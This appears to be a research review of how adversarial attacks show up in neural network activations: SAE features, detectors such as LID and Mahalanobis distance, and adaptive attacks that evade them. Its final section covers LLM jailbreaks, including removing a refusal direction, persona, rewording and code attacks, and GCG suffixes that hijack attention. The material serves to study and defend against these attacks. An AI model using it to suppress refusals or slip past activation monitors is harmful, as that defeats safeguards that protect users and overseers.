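Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for the features that carry this information. Their SAEs expand CLIP's 768 activations for each image patch into 49,152 features. They added misleading words to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and selected the last-layer features whose average strength rose by more than 1. They then included other features with similar directions, for a total of 495, or about 1% of the dictionary, and set them all to zero.

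The table gives CLIP's accuracy on three other collections of pictures with misleading words. It also includes Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before each class name and leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| SAE features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
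| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Setting the features to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 25 points, so other features must also contribute to the errors, at least in the first two collections. The results are still good evidence that these features help cause the mistake, because the researchers chose them for their response to added words, and removing them reduced errors in pictures that had not been used to choose them.

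It is less clear whether SAE features are better than CLIP's own units for this purpose. Joseph and colleagues compared the two on a related problem, in which blond hair misleads CLIP when it classifies celebrities as men or women. In the group with the most errors, suppressing SAE features raised accuracy from 77.8% to at most 81.1%, while suppressing CLIP's own units raised it to at most 78.9%.

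They also turned individual features and units up as far as they would go and counted how many of 5,000 concepts they could make CLIP favour. A quarter of the features in the last layer reached about 550 concepts, and a quarter of the original units reached about 50. But the SAE reached more concepts because it has 64 times as many features as the layer has units. On average, each unit reached more concepts than each feature did.

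### Attacks that people cannot see

A PGD attack doesn't have to add anything a person could name. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether such attacks still work after a layer's activations pass through an SAE. They used another version of CLIP with SAEs of the same size, and made 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images, with attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.02. They then replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without adding back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and ran the later layers on the result.

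| Accuracy with the SAE in place | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Without the SAE, accuracy was 100% on the clean images, 98% on the noisy ones and 0% on the attacked ones. In layers 2, 5 and 8, the SAE preserved almost every correct answer and corrected almost none of the wrong ones. If the attack had depended mainly on directions missing from the SAE's dictionary, the reconstruction would have left them out and should have restored many correct answers.

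Stevinson and colleagues take the result to mean that the reconstruction keeps the changes that cause the error. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because an attacked image counts as wrong whether it keeps the label from the attack or gets a new wrong label from a poor reconstruction. Counting how often the original wrong label remains would separate the two cases.

In layer 11, the SAE repaired 11% of the attacked images but spoiled 14% of the clean ones. The repairs may therefore come from a rougher reconstruction disrupting a finely tuned attack. The researchers call these results preliminary and treat attacked images as unlike the SAEs' training data.

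Rajaram and colleagues used PGD to alter images so that LLaVA-Next favoured a different class in its answer to one question, then compared the SAE features of the original and attacked images. The difference usually involved hundreds of features, rather than the few they had hoped would explain the change of class. The features that changed most seemed random, with no direct connection to the change of class.

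Their SAEs normally use about five features for each token, which is a piece of a word or of an image. Hundreds of changed features would be extraordinary for one token, but much less so for all the tokens of an image. The researchers do not specify which they counted, and they give no figures for random noise of the same size. The attacks were also hard to study because they were fragile, and one that worked for one question often failed for another.

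In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers subtracted the average activations for images of one class from those for a second class, and added the difference to the activations of a new image. LLaVA-Next then described the image as if it showed the second class. Approximating the difference with only 20 SAE features had about the same effect. The dictionary can therefore express a change from one class to another with few features, but the attack apparently changed the answer in some other way.

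### A diffuse change or the wrong dictionary?

The attack may really consist of many small changes, as the interference account would predict. But a single change can also look diffuse if the dictionary has no direction for it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack that adds 0.5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the two features by 0.3 and 0.4. If the dictionary also had a feature for (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone could describe the whole change. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, one missing direction could make a single change look like hundreds of small ones.

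Stevinson and colleagues' result suggests that the dictionary can rebuild much of what makes an attack work, at least in the earlier layers. That doesn't rule out the second explanation. If enough of the dictionary's 49,152 directions are active, they can add up to almost any pattern in 768 dimensions, so the dictionary can reproduce a change accurately even when it describes that change badly.

Typographic attacks are easier to interpret partly because they add writing, which often appears in ordinary photographs on signs and labels, so an SAE has a chance to learn features for it. Joseph and colleagues also knew what they were looking for and could pick out features by comparing pictures with and without added words, whereas nobody knows in advance what an invisible perturbation adds.

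Training an SAE on both clean and attacked images would help decide between the explanations. If a few features then described most attacks, including attacks absent from the training data, the old dictionary was the problem. If hundreds were still needed, the change is probably diffuse. Neither study tested whether the most changed features cause the error, which resetting them to their strengths on the clean image would show.

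Even with a better dictionary, we would still be assuming that a feature means the same thing at any strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered the model towards one task but together steered it towards an unrelated task. A network can therefore respond very differently to the same direction at different strengths, although these directions were trained to have this effect and ordinary features may not behave this way. An attack that pushes a familiar feature to an unusual strength may have an effect that the feature's name does not suggest.

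### Do active features survive a paraphrase?

Features that explain attacks should at least be stable when an input is reworded without changing its meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tests this on small language models with three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before a chosen point, and a major one is a rewrite of the sentence by a language model.

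The study compares the 20 most active features before and after the change, using the Jaccard index:

number of features in both lists ÷ number of features in either list

If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all layers for the SAEs.

| | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
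| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In GPT-2, replacing a single word left about 11 of the top 20 features in place, and rewriting the sentence left about 5. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 17 and 14. Some layers kept far fewer features than the average. The lowest index for any layer in GPT-2 was 0.27 after minor paraphrases and 0.05 after major ones. Other paraphrases might change the features even more.

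Part of the instability may come from the model. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the minor paraphrases, so we should expect its features to change in those cases. Synonyms from a dictionary can also alter the meaning of a sentence. A fairer test would count only paraphrases that change neither the meaning nor the model's prediction.

A claim that "the features changed" evidently also depends on which set of features is read. The researchers repeated the test with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. In GPT-2, the index after minor paraphrases was 0.79 with the transcoders and 0.37 with the SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B the order was reversed, with 0.57 for the transcoders and 0.78 for the SAEs. The two tools read different activations, so these differences don't show that either is better.

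Retraining the SAE to be accurate on a whole region around each input cut the largest provable reconstruction error for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%, but it did not solve the problem. The researchers could prove survival under every change in the region for only two or three of the top 20 features, though more may survive in practice. They think the remaining instability probably comes from GPT-2. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same model and data learned different features, which is another reason to be cautious about explaining an attack with a single SAE.

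### The case for reading neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had turned away from neurons too soon. The essay re-examines InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), the network in which Rathi and Yu patched one channel at a time. Early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

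Cammarata considers the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one meaning and added others step by step, each related to the one before. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

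These are rough figures from preliminary audits, and they depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations the audit includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons of another Qwen model to zero for each input raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9%. Strong activations were also easier than weak ones to predict from a short description of the neuron.

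In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

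Neurons also compare well with SAEs in sparsity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a language model's behaviour takes no more neurons than SAE features, provided the neurons are those inside the model's blocks. Joseph and colleagues compared their features with units of the running total to which the blocks add their outputs, so their comparison doesn't settle the matter for neurons inside the blocks.

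The evidence from image classifiers is less favourable to single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons explain AlexNet less completely than the main directions in which its activations vary, and are harder for people to understand. Much of the evidence on attacks comes from AlexNet and other networks of its generation, which may be harder to read neuron by neuron than the models in the 2026 studies.

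### What ordinary inputs leave open

Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are arguing about which unit researchers should read, but their evidence comes from ordinary inputs, not attacked ones. A neuron that fires for one clear thing in nearly all natural text could still fire for something else when an attacker searches for an input that makes it do so. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about the prompts used to judge neurons, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain what models do in unexpected situations.

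Weak activations could be a particular problem. On ordinary text, a researcher can ignore most of them and lose little, but an attack made of many small aligned changes could work largely through those ignored activations. Even without an attack, many neurons can matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

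Whether a neuron keeps its meaning under attack also depends on what "meaning" refers to. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that a unit can pass one of the tests researchers use for having a single meaning and fail another. The bird-head neuron that Dong and colleagues described no longer fires only for birds when the network is under attack, so it fails a test based on its inputs, but it may still pass one based on its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron inside a transformer block always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the running total. If such a neuron normally adds evidence for "bird", it will push in the same direction when an attacked picture of a truck activates it. Its activation would then be weak evidence of what is in the picture, but could still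 help to explain why the network answered "bird".

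## Can an attack be recognised from activations alone?

Most of the measurements so far compare an attacked image with the clean original. A system in ordinary use doesn't have the original, so it can recognise an attack from the activations only if they are unusual compared with those of natural inputs.

A detector turns the activations into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that do. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Many studies therefore report only the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random legitimate one. The network's own confidence is the easiest score to use, but as *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out, it may miss attacks that produce a confident wrong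 answer.

### Neighbours among the training images

The test in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* collects the labels of an input's nearest training images at each layer. To turn these labels into a score, Papernot and McDaniel count the disagreements with each candidate class j:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

They use 75 neighbours per layer and compare the count with the counts for several hundred labelled images kept out of training. The support for class j is the share of those images with a count at least as high. The class with the most support becomes the prediction, and they call its support the credibility.

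Suppose a network has four layers and an image has 75 neighbours in each, or 300 in total, of which 60 have a label other than "stop sign". If only 30 of 750 held-out images have 60 or more neighbours whose labels differ from the image's own, the support for "stop sign" is 30/750, or 0.04. If no other class has more support, the prediction has very little credibility.

On photographs of traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, while the ordinary network was often more than 90% confident in its wrong answer. But credibility ranks an image against clean ones, so rejecting everything below 0.5 could also reject up to about half of the clean images. A threshold of 0.05 would reject at most about 5% of them but would miss more attacks.

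The neighbours sometimes also give the right class. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the network, the network classified 3.0% of the traffic signs correctly, while the neighbours gave the right class for 74.5%. Under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, the network was right for 6.5% and the neighbours for 13.6%. The basic iterative method evidently moved the activations much closer to those of the wrong class.

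### The dimension of the neighbourhood

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If the training images around a point lie on a flat sheet, doubling the distance takes in four times as many of them. If they fill a three-dimensional cloud, it takes in eight times as many. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates this dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

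LID(x) = −1 ÷ [ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7. Four at distances 3.1, 3.4, 3.7 and 4 give about 8.1, because there are no neighbours closer than 3.1 and all four lie between there and 4.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a high LID because an attack can change every pixel and so push the image off the thin sheet of natural images. Its nearest neighbours would then come from several sheets. They trained a simple classifier on the LID at every layer to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones. The noise was as large as the attack, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting disturbance alone.

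Against a Carlini–Wagner-type attack, the AUC was 0.992 for handwritten digits, 0.989 for CIFAR-10 and 0.976 for photographs of house numbers. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, it was only 0.824. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate attacked images from the rest only after the convolutional layers, and the separation was clear only at the output. Papernot and McDaniel found their sign of ambiguity in the lower layers, so the two methods are probably not detecting the same abnormality.

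### Distance from the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations are from the average for the closest class. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the deviation from the class average in direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training images around their class averages in that direction. If the variance is 25 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.04 to D² in the first and 100 in the second. Small deviations can therefore dominate the score if they are in directions where the training images vary little.

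Lee and colleagues calculated the distances at several layers and trained a simple classifier to combine them. They trained one version on examples from the same attack used in the test, and another only on examples from the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the AUC for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, along with their results for LID.

| | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
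|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, trained on the same attack | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| LID, trained on fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient sign | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, which probably explains why its examples are hard to tell from clean ones. LID also scored only 0.822 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, much lower than the 0.989 Ma and colleagues had found on the same photographs with a different network. The strength of the signal evidently depends on the network and the attack's settings as well as on the measure.

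Lee and colleagues derived their score from the way a network separates classes, but Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the score works for another reason. They ranked the 512 directions in a ResNet's last hidden layer by how much the training images vary in each. A simple classifier that used only the top nine reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

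They then built a detector that used neither the classes nor the top nine directions. It was almost as good as the original, with an AUC of 0.953 rather than 0.959 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The abnormality that exposes the attack is therefore mostly in directions that carry little information about the class of a natural image.

This weakens the link between detecting an attack and explaining the error. The unusual activity may be a by-product of the attack that has little to do with the wrong answer. But it could still contribute, because a direction that barely varies in natural images may affect the logits once an attack moves the activations far along it. Researchers could test this by resetting the activations along those directions to their usual values and checking whether the wrong label remains.

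### Comparing one layer with another

An attack's activations may look normal in each layer even when their sequence across layers does not. Comparing datapaths relies on the same idea. NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking), a detector that Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns which activations clean inputs produce in each layer and which patterns in one layer usually follow those in the layer before. It flags any input that breaks these regularities, which it calls invariants.

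In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) calculated from NIC's published error rates that NIC handled at least 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and at least 68% of ImageNet images with 2/255. Handling an image correctly means classifying the clean version correctly and either rejecting the attacked version or classifying it correctly.

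Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, at the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR and the University of Florence, tracked each input through the whole network by measuring, at every layer, the distance between its activations and reference points that represent the classes. These distances form a trajectory. Attacked inputs tended to stray from the reference points and follow a different trajectory from authentic ones. The researchers tested their detector only against attackers who did not know about it.

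*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) uses a similar trajectory to recover the right answer. It reports that the features of attacked images move gradually from the correct class to the wrong one as they pass through the layers. Once the method has flagged an image, it therefore ignores the last few layers and classifies the image by a vote among several intermediate ones. These are the layers that classify attacked images best, so choosing them requires examples of attacks.

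In *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019) build a graph connecting units whose activations rise and fall together, and describe it by its topology, for example by counting its holes. They use the topology to detect attacks and to judge whether a network will generalise to new images. Seeing whether two units rise and fall together takes many inputs, so the approach suits a batch of images better than a single image.

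*NeuroTrace* (2026) also uses graphs, but builds a separate one for each input, recording which neurons are active and how signals pass between layers. It starts from the hypothesis that attacks disrupt this flow as a whole and don't just change activations locally. The accompanying dataset includes graphs from image classifiers and malware detectors.

### Recent detectors and the attacks they miss

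Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, returned to the directions that a network uses least. This master's thesis ranks the directions in a layer by how strongly the layer's weights act on them, then adds up the squared activation in the weakest ones:

tail energy = sum of (activation along direction i)² over the weakest directions

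An input with more tail energy than a fixed threshold counts as suspicious. Rezaei tested the method on wide residual networks with attacks from AutoAttack. It detected the attacks based on PGD but did less well against FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using the gradient. The tail energy of images from these two attacks overlapped more with that of clean images.

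*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that in the last stage of a ResNet-18, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many sparse-autoencoder features as clean images, while fast gradient sign examples activated only 1.02 times as many. A detector that counted active features in this stage would probably catch PGD examples but miss fast gradient sign examples, which were the easiest for the Mahalanobis detector to recognise.

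Detection also depends on the layer. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies networks split between machines that exchange activations over a noisy connection. Attacked activations were easier to recognise when the split was early. When it was deeper, they looked more like noisy legitimate activations, although accounting for the noise still improved detection.

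Detectors also depend on the network they were built for. *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to transfer them to other networks by describing activations as a graph. The paper stresses that researchers must also test detectors against attacks designed to evade them.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

In one test, Yun and colleagues' score flagged about 80% of attacked images and 5% of noisy ones. Suppose a detector with these rates checks a million images, 1,000 of which have been attacked.

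| | Images | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1,000 | 800 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,750 |

Of the 50,750 alarms, only 800, or about 1.6%, are real. Catching every attack would raise that share only to about 2%, because nearly all the alarms come from legitimate images. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

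Laboratory tests hide this problem because attacks make up a large share of their images. If half the images were attacked, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The AUC can also hide it, because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high to be useful. A detector could have an AUC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks at false-alarm rates below 1%.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Stopping a car or sending 50,000 images to a human reviewer causes much more disruption or work than asking someone to take a second photograph.

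### Attacked images that look natural inside

These detectors all depend on attacked activations looking unusual, but an attack can avoid this by making one image's activations imitate another's, as Sabour and colleagues did. With a budget of 10/255, their attack reduced the distance between the two images' activations in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, to an average of 12% of its original value. In 71 of 100 trials, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the imitated one, and in 95 it shared at least two.

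If the imitation were perfect, all the later layers would match as well. A detector that read only these layers would give the attacked image the same score as the natural one, so it could not flag one without flagging the other.

The actual imitations were imperfect, and Sabour and colleagues used a fairly lenient test of whether their activations looked natural. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped distribution to 15 neighbours of the imitated image and checked whether the altered image was about as probable as other nearby images. But the layer has 4,096 neurons, and 15 points are too few to show how much activations normally vary in most of its directions. The Mahalanobis detector relies mostly on directions in which activations normally vary little, so it might have detected some of the altered images.

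Comparing layers might also expose the attack. Pictures reconstructed from the activations of lower layers looked more like the original image, while those from higher layers looked more like the imitated one. For many handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the attack worked only when the perturbation was large enough to leave visible traces of the imitated image.

The result therefore shows that a small perturbation can cause an error without making the late layers look obviously abnormal, but it does not prove that an attack can always evade every detector. Ordinary attacks probably looked less natural because their loss does not keep the other activations within their usual range.

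### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to avoid the signs it checks for, which is called an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that many lost most of their power against adaptive attacks. Many also failed to detect adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties "believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are in fact not".

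A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to others, as LID was. Ma and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against LID, their own detector, and the attack failed in at least 95.7% of cases on all three datasets. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) points out that other researchers soon got past LID with attacks that made the network more confident in its wrong answer.

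Lu and colleagues then trained a new detector for each level of confidence. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 89% for attacks that barely changed the label, but only 40% to 43% for the more confident ones. When they trained on a mixture of confidence levels, the detection rate was below 45% at every level.

They also tested attacks created using a different network. On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rate was 1%, but this is less serious than it sounds because the target network still classified 96% of those images correctly. The results for handwritten digits are more worrying, because the strongest attacks fooled the target network about 98% of the time and the detector caught only about 31% of them.

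Confidence probably has this effect because an image pushed further into the wrong class looks more like a normal member of it. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested a detector that randomly switches off neurons and measures how much the prediction varies, expecting it to vary more for attacked images. After training on the fast gradient sign method, the detector had an AUC of 0.027 against an attack that kept taking steps after it had succeeded, which means it nearly always scored the attacked images as *less* suspicious than legitimate ones.

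The nearest-neighbour detector may be harder to evade without changing what the picture shows. Papernot and McDaniel tested it with an imitation attack like that of Sabour and colleagues. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, but many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people or seemed to show the new digit, so they were no longer clear adversarial examples. However, the perturbations were large, up to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for house numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and a better attack might have succeeded with smaller ones.

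### Why reliable detection would be a breakthrough

Tramèr proved that detecting an attack and correctly classifying the attacked image are closer in difficulty than they seem. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Suppose a detector is robust up to a distance ε. It classifies a clean image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. The following procedure then turns it into a classifier that always gives the right answer for changes of up to ε/2:

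1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use the label it gives.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the clean image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. The search may find a different input first, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label of any input it accepts there is correct.

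The same argument applies to codes that correct errors in messages. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies but can correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can become a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2. This detector will also reject clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

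Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors by comparing the performance reported for each at a distance ε with that of the best robust classifier available at ε/2. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a robust classifier far better than any that existed. Tramèr's table of these comparisons includes three of the detectors described above.

| | Handled correctly, as claimed for ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
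|---|---|---|
| LID, handwritten digits | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | 96% | 85% |
| NIC, ImageNet | 68% | 55% |

The tests of these detectors are much more likely to have missed stronger attacks than the detectors are to contain an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, because most of the studies tested only fixed attacks. For the calculation, Tramèr treats success against those attacks as a claim about the worst case.

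The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so detection could still be practical when robust classification is not. Tramèr doubts that more computing time would make classifiers much more robust, because the amount of training data seems to be the greater limit. This is a judgement based on current methods and is not part of the proof.

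Detectors can also cope with perturbations twice as large as classifiers can. The best defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this ratio. On CIFAR-10, one classifier is provably correct on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector handles 37% correctly for changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem also concerns only the worst possible attack within a fixed distance, so a detector can still be useful against attackers who don't adapt to it. The proof requires a measure of distance under which two changes in a row never move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that cover part of an image, does not have this property.

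### Which signs are inherent?

By definition, an adversarial example shows one class while the network's late layers lead to another. Nearest-neighbour comparisons and votes among the middle layers can sometimes expose this mismatch, because some attacks leave the earlier layers closer to the true class. But a detector that could always tell what the picture shows would already be a robust classifier, so recognising the mismatch reliably is about as hard as preventing the error.

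To change a network's answer, an attack must change some activations, and a tiny perturbation usually has to grow through the layers. Measuring that change or growth directly requires the original, unperturbed input for comparison. Without it, the attacked input's activations in the late layers may look like those of an ordinary input from the wrong class.

The other signs are a high local dimension, a large deviation in a rarely used direction and a surge in the number of active features. Each is strong for some attacks and weak for others, and no one has shown that any of them is necessary for a wrong answer. They can expose an attacker who uses a standard method and doesn't try to avoid detection, but their absence is poor evidence that an input is safe.

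## Do attacked language models show the same signs?

At each layer, a language model computes a list of activations for each token. An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts but has to add or replace whole tokens in text. The change is therefore usually visible, and no perturbation budget limits its size. The error is often different too, as in a jailbreak, where the model answers a request it was trained to refuse.

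An attacked text also has no obvious clean version to compare it with. Researchers have compared attacked requests with failed attacks on the same request, with harmless requests and with random text. The choice matters because a harmless request on another topic would produce different activations even if the attack had no effect.

### A direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction in activation space. To find it, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and rescaled the difference to a length of 1. Researchers can remove this direction r from a list of activations x by calculating

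x′ = x − (x · r) r

Researchers found a direction in language models' activations that is linked to refusal. They removed it by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Without the direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless ones. The researchers also found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text placed after a request, suppress the direction.

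This looks more concentrated than the changes in image classifiers, where the most influential channel in GoogLeNet typically accounted for about a fifth of the logit gap. But a direction usually involves many neurons, so a change along one direction can still be spread thinly across them.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of unanswerable questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

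Joad and colleagues found that adding almost any of the 11 directions made the three models they tested refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. They therefore describe refusal as a single control that many directions can turn. However, differences between the directions are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything.

When the researchers removed the direction for harmful requests, only 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test became answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together raised this to between 69.5% and 87.1%. They also report that removing the first direction made refusals of harmful requests fall sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the mixed test.

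*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that barely affect one another when removed. Each influenced refusal more than a random direction did, although the effect weakened with each new one. The single direction is therefore a useful summary of how these models refuse, but attacks may be able to prevent a refusal in several ways.

### Different attacks leave different traces

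A model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both directions to compare three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. They read harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at one of the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat system places between the request and the answer. The table shows the pattern in a late layer for successful attacks.

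| | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Attack using a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Attack using rewording | Suppressed | Active |
| Attack using computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the answer begins. But the rewording attack activated that direction and the model still answered, so activating it at this point is evidently not enough to make the model refuse.

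All three attacks had the same outcome but changed these two directions differently. In image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks towards different classes disturbed many of the same early neurons and diverged in later layers. The jailbreaks differ even in a late layer, so a monitor that checks for only one of these patterns could miss the others.

The code attack left activations close to those of harmless requests. At least along the two directions measured, this resembles an attacked image whose activations look like those of an ordinary member of the wrong class.

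Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness direction became strongly active for the persona and rewording attacks, and moderately active for the code attack. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. But they built the direction for this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may respond to any text on a harmful topic. They also measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values.

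### Where a suffix takes effect

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested causation more directly in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They studied suffixes generated by GCG, a standard automated attack, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. Information from a suffix can reach later tokens only through attention, so the researchers stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix.

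In 1,000 successful attacks, blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer nearly always restored refusal, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. Part of this result is unavoidable, because the model computes the first token of its answer from the activations at the last template token. If that token receives nothing from the suffix, the answer should begin much as it would have without one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the opening of the answer fixed in advance. For most suffixes, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

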